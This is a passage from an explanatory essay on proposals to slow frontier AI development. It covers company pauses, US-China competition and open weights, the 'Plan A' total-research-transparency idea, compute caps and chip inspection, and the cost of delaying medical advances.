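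The field does not appear to have slowed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. That acceleration began in April 2024, so it does not show whether the recent pauses worked. But more recent evidence also suggests that the field has not slowed. METR judged in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's loss fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

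A company can pause its work and still speed up overall. Suppose it has doubled its pace and then stops for six weeks of the year. In the other 46 weeks it makes as much progress as it used to make in 92, so over the year it is 77% faster than before. The pauses may have helped fix particular problems, and OpenAI gave something up to make them. But outsiders can't tell how much work actually stopped, because the companies reported the pauses themselves.

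### Chinese developers and open weights

All these proposals are easiest to apply in the United States. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the Americans would be in the top right of the payoff table. Amodei proposes using some of the American lead for safety and preserving the rest with export controls on advanced chips. If the lead were eight months, American companies could take three months longer over their next models and still be ahead, but they could not take twelve. Slowing the leaders might also slow their followers a little, since some developers train models on a rival's outputs (distillation).

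Developers can withdraw a model from their own service, but once they release its weights for anyone to download and run, they cannot take back the copies. Any standard for open-weight models therefore has to apply before release. Supporters of open weights see them as part of a long tradition of building on other people's work. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign a letter making that case this summer. The company instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

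The United States and China have taken a first step with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

### Plan A and total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a much more ambitious proposal, *Plan A*, in July. It is an arms control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to worry that the other is cutting corners. Its main mechanism is "total research transparency". Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and could run any experiment that one researcher can run. Model weights and customers' data would stay secret, with the weights locked away even from the researchers.

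Under total research transparency, each side would watch the other's research and object to whatever it found dangerous, and the two might then agree to ban that work. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, finds this very attractive after working on METR's spring assessment of four companies. She and her colleagues had to justify each question in advance and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the answers. Full transparency would let outsiders notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Checking whether developers followed a rule would be almost trivial, and researchers at rival companies, who know best what to look for, would have a strong incentive to report breaches.

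She also acknowledges that companies would lose most of the value of their trade secrets and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. She expects the world will have to settle for something more limited that relies on outside auditors.

Publishing everything would also give countries and groups outside the deal the methods for building dangerous AI. Plan A therefore depends on controlling who has enough computing power to use those methods.

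### Checking limits on computing power

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to measure, because it depends on chips that only a few companies can make. An agreement could cap the number of operations in a training run, create a register of advanced chips and let inspectors check how the chips are used.

A cap on computing might be set at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second that runs at 40% of that speed does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A company would need about 32,000 of these chips and tens of megawatts of electricity to reach the cap in that time, and a site like that is hard to hide. But if better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two thirds each year, about 11,000 chips would be enough to build an equally capable model after one year, and fewer than 4,000 after two.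 The cap would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

Reinforcement learning makes this even harder. Much of it consists of running copies of a model to produce answers. A company can spread that work over many buildings, and it looks a lot like ordinary customer use. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing as well as where they were, and methods for proving that without exposing a company's secrets are still at the research stage.

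Somebody also has to decide which work a limit covers. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting only the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, so that companies can use the rest for safety. Since companies would relabel their work to escape the limit, Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless research by mistake than miss research that speeds up progress. They admit that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. That would be much easier to inspect, but it would also restrict the safety research that the slowdown is meant to allow.

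Governments have good reason to insist on inspection. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### What a slowdown would cost

Some people oppose a slowdown even if everybody keeps to it. OpenAI argued in its November essay that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power, all of which an agreement between the leading companies could weaken. And if AI can cure diseases, people will die because of a delay. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

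Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a one-year slowdown that delayed a complete cure by a year would lead to about that many deaths, or 0.12% of the world's population. On a simple count of people now alive, the slowdown would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.12 percentage points. People who put the total risk below that should oppose the slowdown, but those who think a year of safety research would reduce the risk by a full percentage point should readily accept it.

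The calculation probably overstates the harm of a slowdown, because medical researchers could keep using existing models and new drugs would still have to go through trials. It also assumes the slowdown would make people safer. If only the careful developers slowed down, patients would wait longer for new drugs, and a less careful developer might still build the dangerous system.
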